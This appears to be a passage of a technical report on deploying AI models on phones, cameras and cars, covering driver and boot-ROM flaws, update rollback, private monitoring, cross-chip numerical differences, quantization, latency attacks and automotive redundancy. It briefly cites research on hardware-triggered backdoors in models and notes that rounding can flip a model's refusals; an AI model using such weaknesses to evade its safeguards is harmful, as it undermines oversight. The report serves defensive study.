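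The Pixel 10 flaw suggests that a vendor's priorities affect how long a fix takes as much as technical difficulty does. Google rated the flaw high from the start and fixed it in about a third of the time it took to fix the equivalent BigWave flaw, which it had first rated moderate. Project Zero reports that this was the first Android driver bug reported by this researcher that a vendor had fixed within 90 days. Google makes both the phone and much of its software, so this one quick fix doesn't show that other Android makers have become faster.

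Qualcomm missed the 90-day deadline for fixing two of the six DSP driver flaws that Google's researchers reported in 2024. One of the two, CVE-2024-49848, was still unfixed after 145 days, when the findings were published. Phone owners would have waited longer, because Qualcomm's fixes also have to go through the phone makers.

All these figures measure the time until the first fix ships, or until some earlier point, so they are best read as minimum delays. They exclude the time owners take to install the fix and the extra wait for people whose phone manufacturers are slower. The delays are most serious for drivers, because Google's threat analysts have reported 16 Android driver flaws used in real attacks since 2023. Project Zero's recommendations include making drivers easier to update, which could help owners of devices with NPUs more than any improvement to the models.

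### A flaw that no update can remove

When a chip starts, it first runs boot code from read-only memory built into the silicon at the factory. This code checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Every later check, including any check on a model file, depends on this first step.

In April 2026, Kaspersky (2026) announced a flaw, CVE-2026-25262, in the boot code of several Qualcomm chips. The code includes a recovery mode that lets repairers load a signed program over USB when a device no longer starts. A mistake in how the code checks the pieces of that program lets an attacker write data anywhere in the device's memory, and so get past the signature checks and take control before the operating system starts.

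Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) lists all versions of seven Qualcomm chip series as affected: MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65, MSM8909, MSM8916, MSM8952 and SDX50. None is a current flagship phone chip. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) says they are used in budget phones, car control units, bank terminals, health monitors and the modems of smart home devices. Kaspersky warns that other Qualcomm chips may have the flaw too.

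Qualcomm learned of the problem in March 2025 and promised to leave it out of future chips, but it can't repair those already sold. Updates to software that runs later can fix other vulnerabilities, but the faulty code will still run first.

The attacker needs physical access to the device. Kaspersky says a few minutes are enough, although its advisory rates the attack as highly complex. Repair shops, border checks and the supply chain are therefore the main risks. The researchers could not confirm that malware would survive a complete power loss, so draining the battery should probably remove it. An ordinary restart may not, because the malware can imitate one. A battery-powered tracker will eventually run out of power, but a control unit wired permanently to a car's battery may stay on for years.

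### Releasing a model in stages

Since developers can't take back an update from every device at once, they usually send it to a small share of devices first. If a fault affects a share f of devices, the chance that at least one of the first n devices shows it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a crash affects one phone in 10,000, a first rollout stage of 10,000 phones has a 63% chance of including at least one affected phone, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. But if the crash occurs only with one maker's NPU driver, testing on a million phones with other chips won't reveal it.

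The formula also assumes that someone notices the fault. A crash produces an error report, but a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed because it looks just like a right one.

### Going back to an older version

Developers sometimes need to undo an update, but attackers may want to do the same. An old driver with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can reinstall it can exploit the flaw again. To prevent such a rollback, a device can reject any version below a minimum number stored where ordinary software can't change it.

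This protection can also stop the developer from restoring an older model. Suppose version 8 of the skin model fixes a weakness that let slightly altered photos fool version 7, but misses more melanomas on dark skin. Phones that have already raised their minimum version to 8 will not install version 7 again. If the minimum is still 7, the developer can restore the old model, but an attacker can restore it too.

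One compromise is to keep both versions for a while and raise the minimum only when the new one has proved reliable. AICore's three days would be long enough to catch a model that crashes, but not to find out whether the skin model misses melanomas, which may take months of biopsies.

The developer can also sign the old weights again as version 9. Phones will accept the higher number at any time, but they have to download the model again, and the old weakness returns. A third option is to raise the minimum version only for updates that fix a security flaw. This suits models better than drivers, because an old model is often just less accurate, while an old driver may let an app take over the phone.

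Returning quickly to the previous version also takes storage, because the device has to keep both the old and new versions. A phone usually has room to keep both for three days. A camera with 16 megabytes of flash storage can't hold two copies of a 9-megabyte package containing the software and model, so the update has to overwrite the old version. If the power fails halfway through, the camera may not start again.

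### Noticing a bad model without seeing the photos

A developer who runs the skin model on a server can have dermatologists check a sample of photos every month. When the model runs on the phone, the developer doesn't receive the photos, so errors are hard to find. For example, a new phone camera might make skin look redder and cause the model to miss melanomas on that phone alone.

The usual technical reports from devices reveal little about whether a driver update has made a model less accurate. For apps that use the shared LiteRT runtime, Google collects error codes, speed measurements and the type of phone and accelerator, but not the inputs. This data could show that an update has doubled the time a model takes to run, but not that the model has started classifying melanomas as harmless.

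Private aggregate measurement can fill part of the gap. It lets the developer learn about the whole group of users without learning much about any one of them. In a simple version, called randomized response, the phone flips a virtual coin after each check. On heads it reports the model's real answer. On tails it flips again and reports "suspicious" or "harmless" at random. If q is the share of real answers that are "suspicious", the expected share of "suspicious" reports is

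r = q/2 + 1/4

so the developer can estimate q as 2r − 1/2. If 27.5% of the reports are "suspicious", about 5% of the real answers were.

A single report reveals little about a user. Before seeing it, the developer would estimate a 5% chance that the user had a suspicious result. A "suspicious" report raises this only to about 14%, because most such reports come from the coin flips, not the user's actual result. But if the phone sent many reports about the same mole, each with new coin flips, the developer could gradually work out the actual result. The app therefore has to limit how often it reports.

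The noise makes this method much more accurate for large groups than for small ones. With 100,000 reports, the estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 reports from owners of one unusual phone, the margin is about 5.5 points, which is larger than the estimate. Faults that affect only one chip or camera are therefore the hardest to find.

Secure aggregation avoids most of this noise. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number. One phone adds it to its report and the other subtracts it. If two phones have the answers 1 and 0 and share the number 57, they send 58 and −57. The server can't determine which phone had the 1, but the sum is still exactly 1. The method must handle phones that disconnect partway through, and the group must be large enough that the total doesn't reveal anyone's answer.

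Even an exact total of the model's answers doesn't show how many were right. If the share of "suspicious" answers falls from 5% to 3%, the model may be missing melanomas, or the app may have gained younger users. To tell which, the developer needs some photos with known diagnoses, perhaps from clinics whose patients have agreed to share them. The app could also include a few test photos and run the model on them after every update. This would detect a damaged model file or a faulty driver, but not colour changes caused by a new camera.

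### When support ends

A phone from a large maker may get updates for years, but the maker of a cheap camera earns nothing from fixing it after the sale. The camera keeps recognizing people after updates stop, so its owner may not realize anything has changed. Meanwhile, unfixed flaws accumulate in its driver and network software, and the model isn't updated to handle new ways of fooling it.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act regulates security updates mainly through disclosure. Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. They must also offer a way to report flaws and avoid default passwords that are easy to guess or the same on every device. The rules set no minimum length for the update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one.

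The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, requiring a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter (Article 13, reproduced by Springlex, 2024). According to a recital reproduced by Prighter, products whose hardware can't run the newest operating system should still get security updates for at least the latest version they can run. However, a security update does not have to include a better model.

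Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, products placed on the market before then are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act therefore doesn't require the maker of a camera sold this Christmas to provide five years of fixes.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers send these reports through a single platform, which is now live (Markovic, 2026,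 *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). They must also inform affected users.

These reporting duties cover products already on the market, including the baby monitors and smartwatches that The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* gives as examples. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they continue after support ends, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not. The maker of a camera that is no longer supported might therefore have to report an attack within a day but not have to fix the vulnerability.

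The 24-hour limit is for reporting flaws, not fixing them, and it covers only flaws that attackers are using. A case like the Qualcomm driver flaw behind the crash logs would qualify if it came to light today. A flaw that only researchers have exploited would not, and neither would a model that has simply become less accurate.

Some makers of cheap devices go out of business before their products wear out. Under the Act (text on EUR-Lex), a distributor that learns of this must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, the product's users. Owners would then know that no more fixes were coming and could disconnect the device from the network or replace it.

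## Does the same model give the same answer on every chip?

The same model can give different answers on different chips because chips round numbers differently and their software rearranges the calculation in different ways. In a 2026 test, a model gave different answers for about 4% of 1,000 pictures on chips with different 8-bit routines, although its accuracy barely changed. A hot phone may also lose 40% of its speed within a few requests, so an answer can come too late to be useful. Accidental hardware errors are much rarer. Servers have all of these problems in some form.

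### Rounding and the order of a sum

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A neuron may add thousands of products, and each chip groups them to suit its own circuits. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes two GPUs whose results differ for this reason, so that the same input can get a different label on each. This is mainly a risk when the model's two highest scores are almost tied.

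Even 8-bit models can give different results on different chips. The chip adds the products as 32-bit integers, which gives the same sum in any order, but it then has to scale each sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. If the sum is 2,500 and the scale factor is 0.001, the result is 2.5. Some chips round this up to 3, and others round it to the nearest even number, 2. A chip that stores the factor slightly too low, as 0.000999, gets 2.4975 and also rounds it to 2. Later layers can amplify the difference.

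Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured how often this changes the final answer. Shin, who works at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran an 8-bit image classifier on several devices and compared their answers for 1,000 pictures:

| Pair of chips | Same 8-bit routines? | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs of an Nvidia Jetson and a Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 |
| CPUs of a Raspberry Pi 5 and a simpler Arm board | No | 965 |
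| CPUs of a Raspberry Pi 5 and an Intel PC | No | 958 |
| GPU and CPU of a Jetson | No | 961 |
| DEEPX NPU and the CPU beside it | No, and different scales | 939 |

With 32-bit numbers, every pair Shin tested agreed on all 1,000 pictures. The first four rows are for the same model file with the same scales, so the disagreements must come from the 8-bit routines. The DEEPX compiler doesn't accept outside scales and quantizes the model itself. Its row is probably closest to what an app developer would see, because phone NPUs often come with their own quantization tools. Shin tested only one device of each kind, and another model could give a different rate.

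One proposed fix is to make every scale a power of two, so that chips can rescale a sum by shifting its bits. This had worked for two routines on a single GPU. Shin tried it on the PC and the Raspberry Pi, but the coarser scales reduced agreement from 958 pictures to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

*MLVC* (2026), which presents a video codec based on a neural network, also compared the outputs of a very simple model across devices, and no two GPUs or NPUs produced identical results. Small differences often don't matter to a person. In *Phase Matters* (2026), a phone's CPU and NPU described the same photo of a cat in different words, but both captions were correct.

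### What the software changes

When the runtime moves an unsupported operation from the NPU to the CPU, the result can change because the CPU may use a different number format. *Mind the Gap: Revealing Inconsistencies Across Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that some operations switch to the CPU without any warning, so the app may not detect the switch.

Compilers also fuse operations, such as multiplying by the weights, adding the constant and setting negative results to zero, into a single step. This reduces memory reads and writes and can skip a rounding step, so small differences in results are normal. Large differences are bugs, like the one described in a post on Apple's developer forum, *_FusedMatMul with [BiasAdd, Relu] produces incorrect results in graph mode*. A fused operation on a Mac's GPU gave results that were wrong by tens of units, but the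 results were correct when the software ran the same steps separately.

An operating system update can introduce such a bug into an app that hasn't changed. In *CoreML regression between macOS 26.0.1 and macOS 26.1 Beta*, developers describe audio models that worked on the CPU but gave corrupted results on the NPU or GPU after the update. Another thread, *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, reports a model that fails on M1 Macs but works on newer ones. These are individual developers' reports, so they don't show how common such failures are.

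Some formulas are safe with 32-bit numbers but fail with 16. According to *Silent FP16 Overflow in coremltools*, Apple's Neural Engine calculates in 16-bit floating point, where the largest number is 65,504. Some object detectors use the function

softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

For x = 12, the answer is about 12, but eˣ is about 163,000, which doesn't fit. The developer who wrote the post found that the Neural Engine returned 0 for any x above 10.4, without an error message. The developer's solution is to rewrite the function as

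max(x, 0) + ln(1 + e^(−|x|))

This is mathematically identical, but the exponential can never exceed 1.

The most dangerous failure in Shin's study was also silent. Shin submitted a model with its own 8-bit scales to Qualcomm's tools for the Hexagon NPU. The model compiled and ran normally, but the NPU did not use the scales, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Qualcomm's own quantization tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. A developer would notice the drop immediately by testing on the real chip, but not by checking only that the model compiles and runs.

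### Before the model sees the picture

A phone's camera can affect a model's answer more than the processor does. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), several phones photographed the same objects under the same conditions, and 14% to 17% of predictions were unstable across phones. Most of the instability came from how each phone processes and compresses its pictures. Different processors and operating systems had very little effect. Those phones are old, but the cause remains because today's phones process pictures even more.

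How the app resizes the picture also affects the result. Shin found that changing the resizing method lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times as much as quantizing the model did. The skin app's developer should therefore test with photos from many phones instead of sending the same files to each NPU.

Sometimes two phones run different models. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a developer ran the same 50 tasks through Apple's language model on two phones with the same version of iOS. The iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 and the iPhone 16 only 30. Apple replied that the newer phone used the 20-billion-parameter model and the older one the 3-billion-parameter model. Developers can check which model is running, and Apple suggested writing a separate prompt for each.

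### How equal accuracy hides changed answers

Suppose the skin app's developer tests 10,000 photos, including 100 melanomas, on two chips:

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas detected | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless marks correctly cleared | 9,400 of 9,900 | 9,420 of 9,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Chip B misses 20 more melanomas but correctly clears 20 more harmless marks. The number of changed answers can be much larger than 40. If chip B wrongly flags 170 harmless marks that chip A cleared, and clears 190 that chip A wrongly flagged, the net gain is still 20. Including the 20 people whose melanomas only chip B misses, 380 people get a different answer. The developer can find these changes by comparing the two chips' answers photo by photo and by counting rare diagnoses separately.

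Confidence scores change more often than labels. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and ran each under different conditions. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed 3.1% of decisions based on a confidence threshold and replaced 12.7% of the items ranked in the top 1%. An app that refers users to a doctor above a certain score could therefore refer someone under one number format but not the other, even when the most likely diagnosis stays the same.

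### What quantization costs

Storing only the weights in 4 bits has fairly predictable results across chips. Quantizing the activations, which are the values that pass from one layer to the next, is riskier. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, tested language models on four recent phones with Qualcomm chips. They measured perplexity, which is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

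where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives that token a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. Lower is better.

| Model | 4-bit weights, CPU | 4-bit weights, NPU | 4-bit weights and 16-bit integer activations, NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26.75 | 26.79 | 37.89 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 20.15 | 20.15 | 23.62 |
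| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 18.11 | 18.17 | 22.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 13.59 | over 1,000 | 16.27 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 11.42 | over 1,000 | 12.57 |

Sixteen bits can still be too coarse because the scales are fixed in advance, and a single scale may have to cover 262,144 values. One extreme value makes all the others less precise. Part of the increase in the last column comes from differences between runtimes. Within Qualcomm's runtime, quantizing the activations raised perplexity by 20.7% for the smaller Llama model and 4.7% for the larger one. In return, the models ran more than twice as fast and used less than half the energy per token, so developers have a strong reason to accept the higher perplexity.

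The two values over 1,000 mean the model's output was useless. Cai and colleagues traced them to an open-source runtime's code for the NPU, where a direct memory access (DMA) transfer read past the end of its data. The same models worked properly on the CPU and GPU.

Vision models can lose much more accuracy. Shin quantized DETR, an object detector, to 8 bits, and its score on a standard test fell by 43%. For small objects, the score fell by 77% to 85%. On a security camera, small objects would often be the people furthest away. The DEEPX compiler avoided this loss by leaving most of the network on the CPU at 32 bits, but each picture then took about a second to process.

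Less-used languages and refusals need separate tests. Researchers at Cohere reported in 2024 that quantization hurt languages with non-Latin scripts most, and that automatic tests understated the damage. In Japanese, scores fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests but by 16.0% in human evaluations. Those models had at least 8 billion parameters, and a small phone model may lose even more quality. A refusal often depends on the first few tokens of the answer, so rounding could change whether the model refuses a borderline request. Perplexity on ordinary text would hardly reveal this, because such text contains few refusals.

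### When the right answer comes too late

A chip's power use is roughly proportional to

V² × f

where V is its voltage and f is its clock speed. A slower clock usually allows a lower voltage, so reducing both by 20% leaves 0.8³, or about half, of the power. Phones have no fans, so when they get too hot they slow down in this way, which is called throttling.

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had several devices write the same long essay 20 times in a row with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An iPhone 16 Pro slowed from about 40 tokens per second to about 24 within a few essays, so its 819-token answer took 35 seconds instead of 20. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by about 15%, to about 10 tokens per second. Both phones ran the model on their GPUs. A Hailo NPU attached to a Raspberry Pi produced only 6.9 tokens per second, but its speed hardly varied.

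NPUs generally run cooler than CPUs. In *Phase Matters*, 15 minutes of continuous work on a Snapdragon phone's CPU heated the phone to 82°C, and the chip slowed down. On the NPU, the temperature levelled off at 66°C and the chip kept its speed.

An app may not be able to tell when a phone has recovered from a slowdown caused by heat. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training a model on an iOS phone for an hour, after which each step took 2.17 times as long as at the start. The phone regained 95% of the lost speed within six minutes of stopping, but iOS took 26 minutes to report a normal temperature state. Training is more demanding than inference, so this is close to a worst case.

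Peak figures can be misleading even when the phone is cool. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, the same NPU processed a prompt at 1,464 tokens per second with Qualcomm's runtime and at 115 with an open-source one, which didn't use the chip's matrix hardware. The NPU was usually slower than the CPU at generating answers. Quantization can also slow a model down. Shin found that an 8-bit classifier ran 1.65 times slower than the 32-bit version on an Arm CPU that lacked an instruction for multiplying and adding small integers.

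Memory limits can stop a model from running at all. In *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, a developer reports that a 7.3-gigabyte model failed to load on an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory. The system's recommended limit for GPU memory was about 8 gigabytes, and a model needs working memory in addition to its weights. Phones also close background apps to free memory, so an assistant may have to reload its model before it can answer.

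### Several models on one chip

Phones may run several models at once, for example to track a face and recognize speech during a video call. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-DNN Inference on Mobile Devices through Heterogeneous Processor Co-Execution*, measured how long a small image classifier took when several copies ran together:

| Phone and chip | One copy | Two copies | Four copies |
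|---|---|---|---|
| Redmi K50 Pro, MediaTek NPU | 1.9 ms | 2.1 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Huawei P20, NPU | 70 ms | 220 ms | 429 ms |
| Xiaomi 6, Qualcomm DSP | 47 ms | 277 ms | 609 ms |

The MediaTek NPU, the newest of the three, was only 27% slower with four copies, while the Xiaomi took 13 times as long. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones date from 2018 and 2017, so current phones should slow down less. But a larger model can still keep a modern NPU busy, and Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a language model and an object detector slowed each other down when they shared one.

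Delays become much worse once work arrives faster than the chip can finish it. If a camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds and the models need 36 milliseconds for each, the system falls 3 milliseconds further behind with every frame and is almost a second late after ten seconds. *Puzzle* (2025) reports that sending every model to the NPU caused such a build-up that the system failed, even though the NPU was the fastest processor for each model. Its scheduler avoids this by splitting models into smaller pieces, so urgent work doesn't wait for a long job to finish. For live video, an app can also skip old frames.

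### Inputs that slow a model down

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs that an attacker can use to delay a model by making it do extra work. The final answer may stay correct, so checking the model's accuracy would miss the attack.

Many object detectors first propose a large number of boxes, then compare them to remove duplicates. In the worst case, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes, but about 12.5 million for a picture that makes the detector propose 5,000. With a language model, the attacker can try to provoke a very long answer. Generating a 2,000-token answer takes at least 20 times as much computation as generating a 100-token one, and uses correspondingly more battery power.

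Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The battery-draining inputs mentioned earlier cancel that saving by making a layer produce fewer zeros. Most ordinary GPU routines multiply the zeros anyway, so an attacker who develops such an input on one phone can't assume it will work on another.

Gu and colleagues recommend limiting the work before a computationally heavy step begins. Limiting the number of boxes the detector compares helps, but might discard a real person in a crowded street. A limit of ten final results comes too late if the detector has already compared 5,000 boxes. Whether the delay causes harm also depends on the time available. An extra 20 milliseconds would hardly matter in the skin app, but might make a camera miss its next frame.

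### When the hardware makes a mistake

Hardware can also give a wrong answer without any bug or attacker. Cosmic rays create neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can release enough charge to flip a bit. Ageing makes transistors switch more slowly, so a result may not be ready when the clock ticks. A chip with a manufacturing defect can pass the factory's tests and make errors only with certain values or at certain temperatures. Unlike a particle strike, which causes a single error, a defect can produce wrong answers for as long as the phone is in use.

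Researchers reported in 2022 that they had tested Google's Coral Edge TPU in neutron beams. The fast-neutron tests delivered the equivalent of more than 30 million years of natural exposure. The chips made many errors, but most changed a layer's results only slightly and didn't alter the detected objects or the picture's label.

Data centres provide better figures on errors in normal use. Google reported in 2021 that it found a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs to silent data corruption, or one for every 3.5 million GPU-hours, not counting errors that nobody noticed. At the same rate, a phone that used its NPU for an hour a day would have one error about every 9,700 years, while 100 million such phones would have about 28 a day in total. This is only a rough guide, because phone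 chips are smaller and do less work. The errors would also be spread unevenly, since a few defective phones could account for most of them.

The main defences differ in cost and coverage:

| Defence | What it detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Flipped bits in memory | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64 |
| Range check | Values far larger than any seen in testing | One or two comparisons per value |
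| Checksum | Most errors in a layer's multiplications | About 0.1% more multiplications for a layer with 1,000 neurons |
| Computing twice | Temporary errors | Twice the time and energy, or a second chip |

Typical error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in each group of bits and detects two. It is standard in data centres but less common in phones and cheap devices, and it doesn't detect multiplication errors inside the NPU. A range check catches the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can cause, but it is less useful for 8-bit integers.

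To add a checksum, the developer gives a layer one extra neuron whose weights are the sums of the other neurons' weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 2 and 1, and two neurons with the weights (3, 4) and (2, −1). They give 10 and 3. The extra neuron has the weights (5, 3) and gives 13, which matches 10 + 3. If a fault changes the 10 to 12, the two outputs add up to 15 and no longer match. The check uses the integer sums before the chip rounds them, so any mismatch means an error. Floating-point sums need some tolerance for rounding.

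Computing twice on the same circuit can miss a permanent defect, because the defect may produce the same wrong answer both times. A different chip could reveal it, but in Shin's tests, healthy chips with different 8-bit routines disagreed on about 4% of pictures. A system that treated every disagreement as a fault would therefore raise frequent false alarms, which is a particular problem for cars that use two different chips as a safeguard. A cheaper option is for the app to periodically run the same stored test photos that can be used to check an update. Comparing the results with those from a healthy device of the same type could reveal a defect.

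### Are servers more consistent?

Changing the server's hardware can also change the answer. Wen and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial models and compared their outputs on several accelerators with those on an Nvidia H200. Agreement was 99.8% for AMD, 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for a Mac. These models combined random pieces of real ones and received random inputs, so the rates for ordinary models may be quite different. In *Learning Without Clocks* (2026), two kinds of Nvidia GPU gave different predictions for 11 of 99 audio clips. That network was an unusual type whose neurons fire only above a threshold, which can amplify tiny differences.

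A server may also process a request differently depending on what other requests it is handling. To save time, it groups several users' texts into a batch and pads the shorter ones to the same length. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the padding altered 10% of labels on average. All the changes occurred in models based on the older GPT-2 design, which counted the padding when numbering the words. The two newer models they tested had no changes. Changing the batch size almost never altered a label.

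A phone usually handles one request at a time, which avoids most of this variation. Kasa and colleagues also tested a Galaxy S25 and a Pixel 8a, comparing each phone only with itself. With 32-bit numbers, or with 8-bit numbers and fixed scales, the phones' CPUs gave bit-for-bit identical results whatever other texts were in the batch. When the scales were recalculated for each batch, every probability changed slightly, but the labels stayed the same.

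A single phone can therefore be more consistent than a busy server, but developers have far more control over servers. They can choose one type of chip, delay a driver update and test the exact combination of chip and driver that every user will get. An app on thousands of phone models runs on many different combinations.

One option for both is to recalculate only the results where the top two labels have similar scores. In a server test, Kasa and colleagues repeated the 22% of requests with the smallest gap between those scores, using 32-bit numbers and processing one text at a time. This caught all 44 labels that the faster method had changed. The skin app could similarly rerun photos with close scores on the CPU. This would reduce the differences between NPUs, but not those between cameras.

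## What is different when the chip helps to drive a car?

When a chip helps to drive a car, a late or wrong answer can kill someone, so carmakers duplicate the computer and follow safety standards that phone makers don't have to follow. A second chip protects against broken hardware, but if it runs the same model, it makes the same mistakes. Researchers have made one car on the US market miss real stop signs, and others have made two commercial cars see signs that weren't there. Updates are also riskier in cars, and a faulty one in October 2025 could cut a Jeep's drive power while it was moving.

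### Why the computer has to be in the car

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 1.5 metres if its own computer takes 50 milliseconds to respond. It covers 9 metres during a network delay of 300 milliseconds, not counting the time the server needs to run the model.

The difference of 7.5 metres matters because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end. Suppose two cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and the first stops just short of a stationary lorry. The second starts braking 7.5 metres later, so it hits the lorry at

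v = √(2 × 8 × 7.5) ≈ 11 metres per second

or almost 40 km/h. A server might often answer faster than this, but engineers have to plan for the slowest answer, and in a tunnel there may be none. Cars therefore run their driving models locally, although robotaxis that ask remote staff for help have stalled in traffic when it was slow to come.

### Two driving computers

Nvidia's *In-Vehicle Computing* describes a board with two Drive AGX Thor chips, which the company says provides the redundancy needed for level 4 driving. At level 4, the car drives itself under defined conditions without a person ready to take over. According to Nvidia's *DRIVE Hyperion*, the platform's current version, Hyperion 10, also has 14 cameras, 9 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

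Tesla designs its own chips. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, took apart the Hardware 4 board that Tesla introduced in 2023. The board has two 12-volt inputs and two identical chips, each with its own memory and storage. Each chip contains 20 CPU cores, a three-core NPU, and small extra processors for safety and security.

| Computer | Chips | Rated speed of each chip |
|---|---|---|
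| Tesla Hardware 3 (2019) | 2 | 72 TOPS |
| Tesla Hardware 4 (2023) | 2 | over 216 TOPS |
| Nvidia Hyperion 8 | 2 | about 254 TOPS |
| Nvidia Hyperion 10 | 2 | 1,000 TOPS |

The figure for Hardware 4 is somewhat uncertain, because three cores with the older chip's 96 × 96 grid would reach only about 122 TOPS at the new chip's clock speed. Either the new chip's grids are larger or the figure is based on some other assumption.

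Tesla said in 2019 that each chip on its earlier board makes its own driving plan, that the two chips compare plans before the car acts, and that the car can keep driving if one chip fails. This backup works only if one chip can do all the work alone. A carmaker could instead divide the work between the chips and run a larger model, but if one failed, the car would have to switch to a smaller model, perhaps just good enough to stop at the roadside. A car with an attentive driver can also hand over control, but a level 4 car can't rely on a driver to take over.

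Two chips on one board still share some risks. Water or a cooling failure could disable both.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. The carmaker lists what could go wrong and rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (1 to 3). The standard combines the ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and lower totals require only ordinary quality control.

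These ratings are illustrations, since each carmaker has to justify its own:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Difficulty of avoiding harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering turns sharply by itself on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The display shows too high a speed limit to a driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| A driverless car obeys the same wrong limit | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

The last two rows could involve the same chip and the same model. The level rises because nobody is there to notice the error.

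For ASIL D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, that would mean less than one such failure every 100 days. The data-centre GPUs described earlier had known silent errors at almost 30 times the target rate, though only some such errors would be dangerous in a car.

Nvidia calls Hyperion 10 "ASIL-D capable", which means a carmaker can use it in a system that meets level D. Nvidia (2025) announced that Hyperion had passed safety assessments by two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The carmaker still has to show that its own software, sensors and brakes together meet the standard.

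### Processors that check each other

Lockstep is a common way to detect hardware faults. Two CPU cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their results every clock cycle. Designers often run the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that a brief voltage disturbance hits the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. If the results differ, the circuit raises an alarm.

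When two cores run the same calculation in lockstep and their results differ, the mismatch doesn't show which one is right, so the system has to restart, switch to a backup or give control to the driver. With three cores, the system could use the majority result, but this takes more silicon and power. An NPU is usually too large to duplicate just for checking, so designers tend to combine error-correcting memory, checksums and regular self-tests. In Tesla's 2019 chip, a small lockstep processor made the final check on commands to the steering and brakes.

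All of these methods look for a difference between two calculations that should match, so they cannot detect a mistake in the model that affects both calculations equally. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given journey. If the failures are independent, both chips fail on 1 journey in 10 billion. But if the model fails to recognize an overturned lorry on 1 journey in 100,000, both chips miss it, and the second chip does not reduce that risk. In Shin's tests, two chips with the same 8-bit routines agreed even on the pictures they got wrong.

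A different model on the second chip helps only as far as it makes different mistakes. The chance that models A and B both miss something is

P(A and B miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does)

If a car uses two models, A and B, to detect pedestrians, each may miss 1% of them in heavy rain. If their errors are unrelated, 0.01% of pedestrians go undetected by both. If B misses 40% of the pedestrians that A misses, that figure is 0.4%, which is 40 times as many. Models trained on similar pictures probably miss many of the same pedestrians.

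Radar and lidar can help when darkness or glare impairs a camera, because these conditions affect them much less. However, radar can't read a speed limit sign. The carmaker also has to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles, but it will also brake unnecessarily more often, which can cause a rear-end collision.

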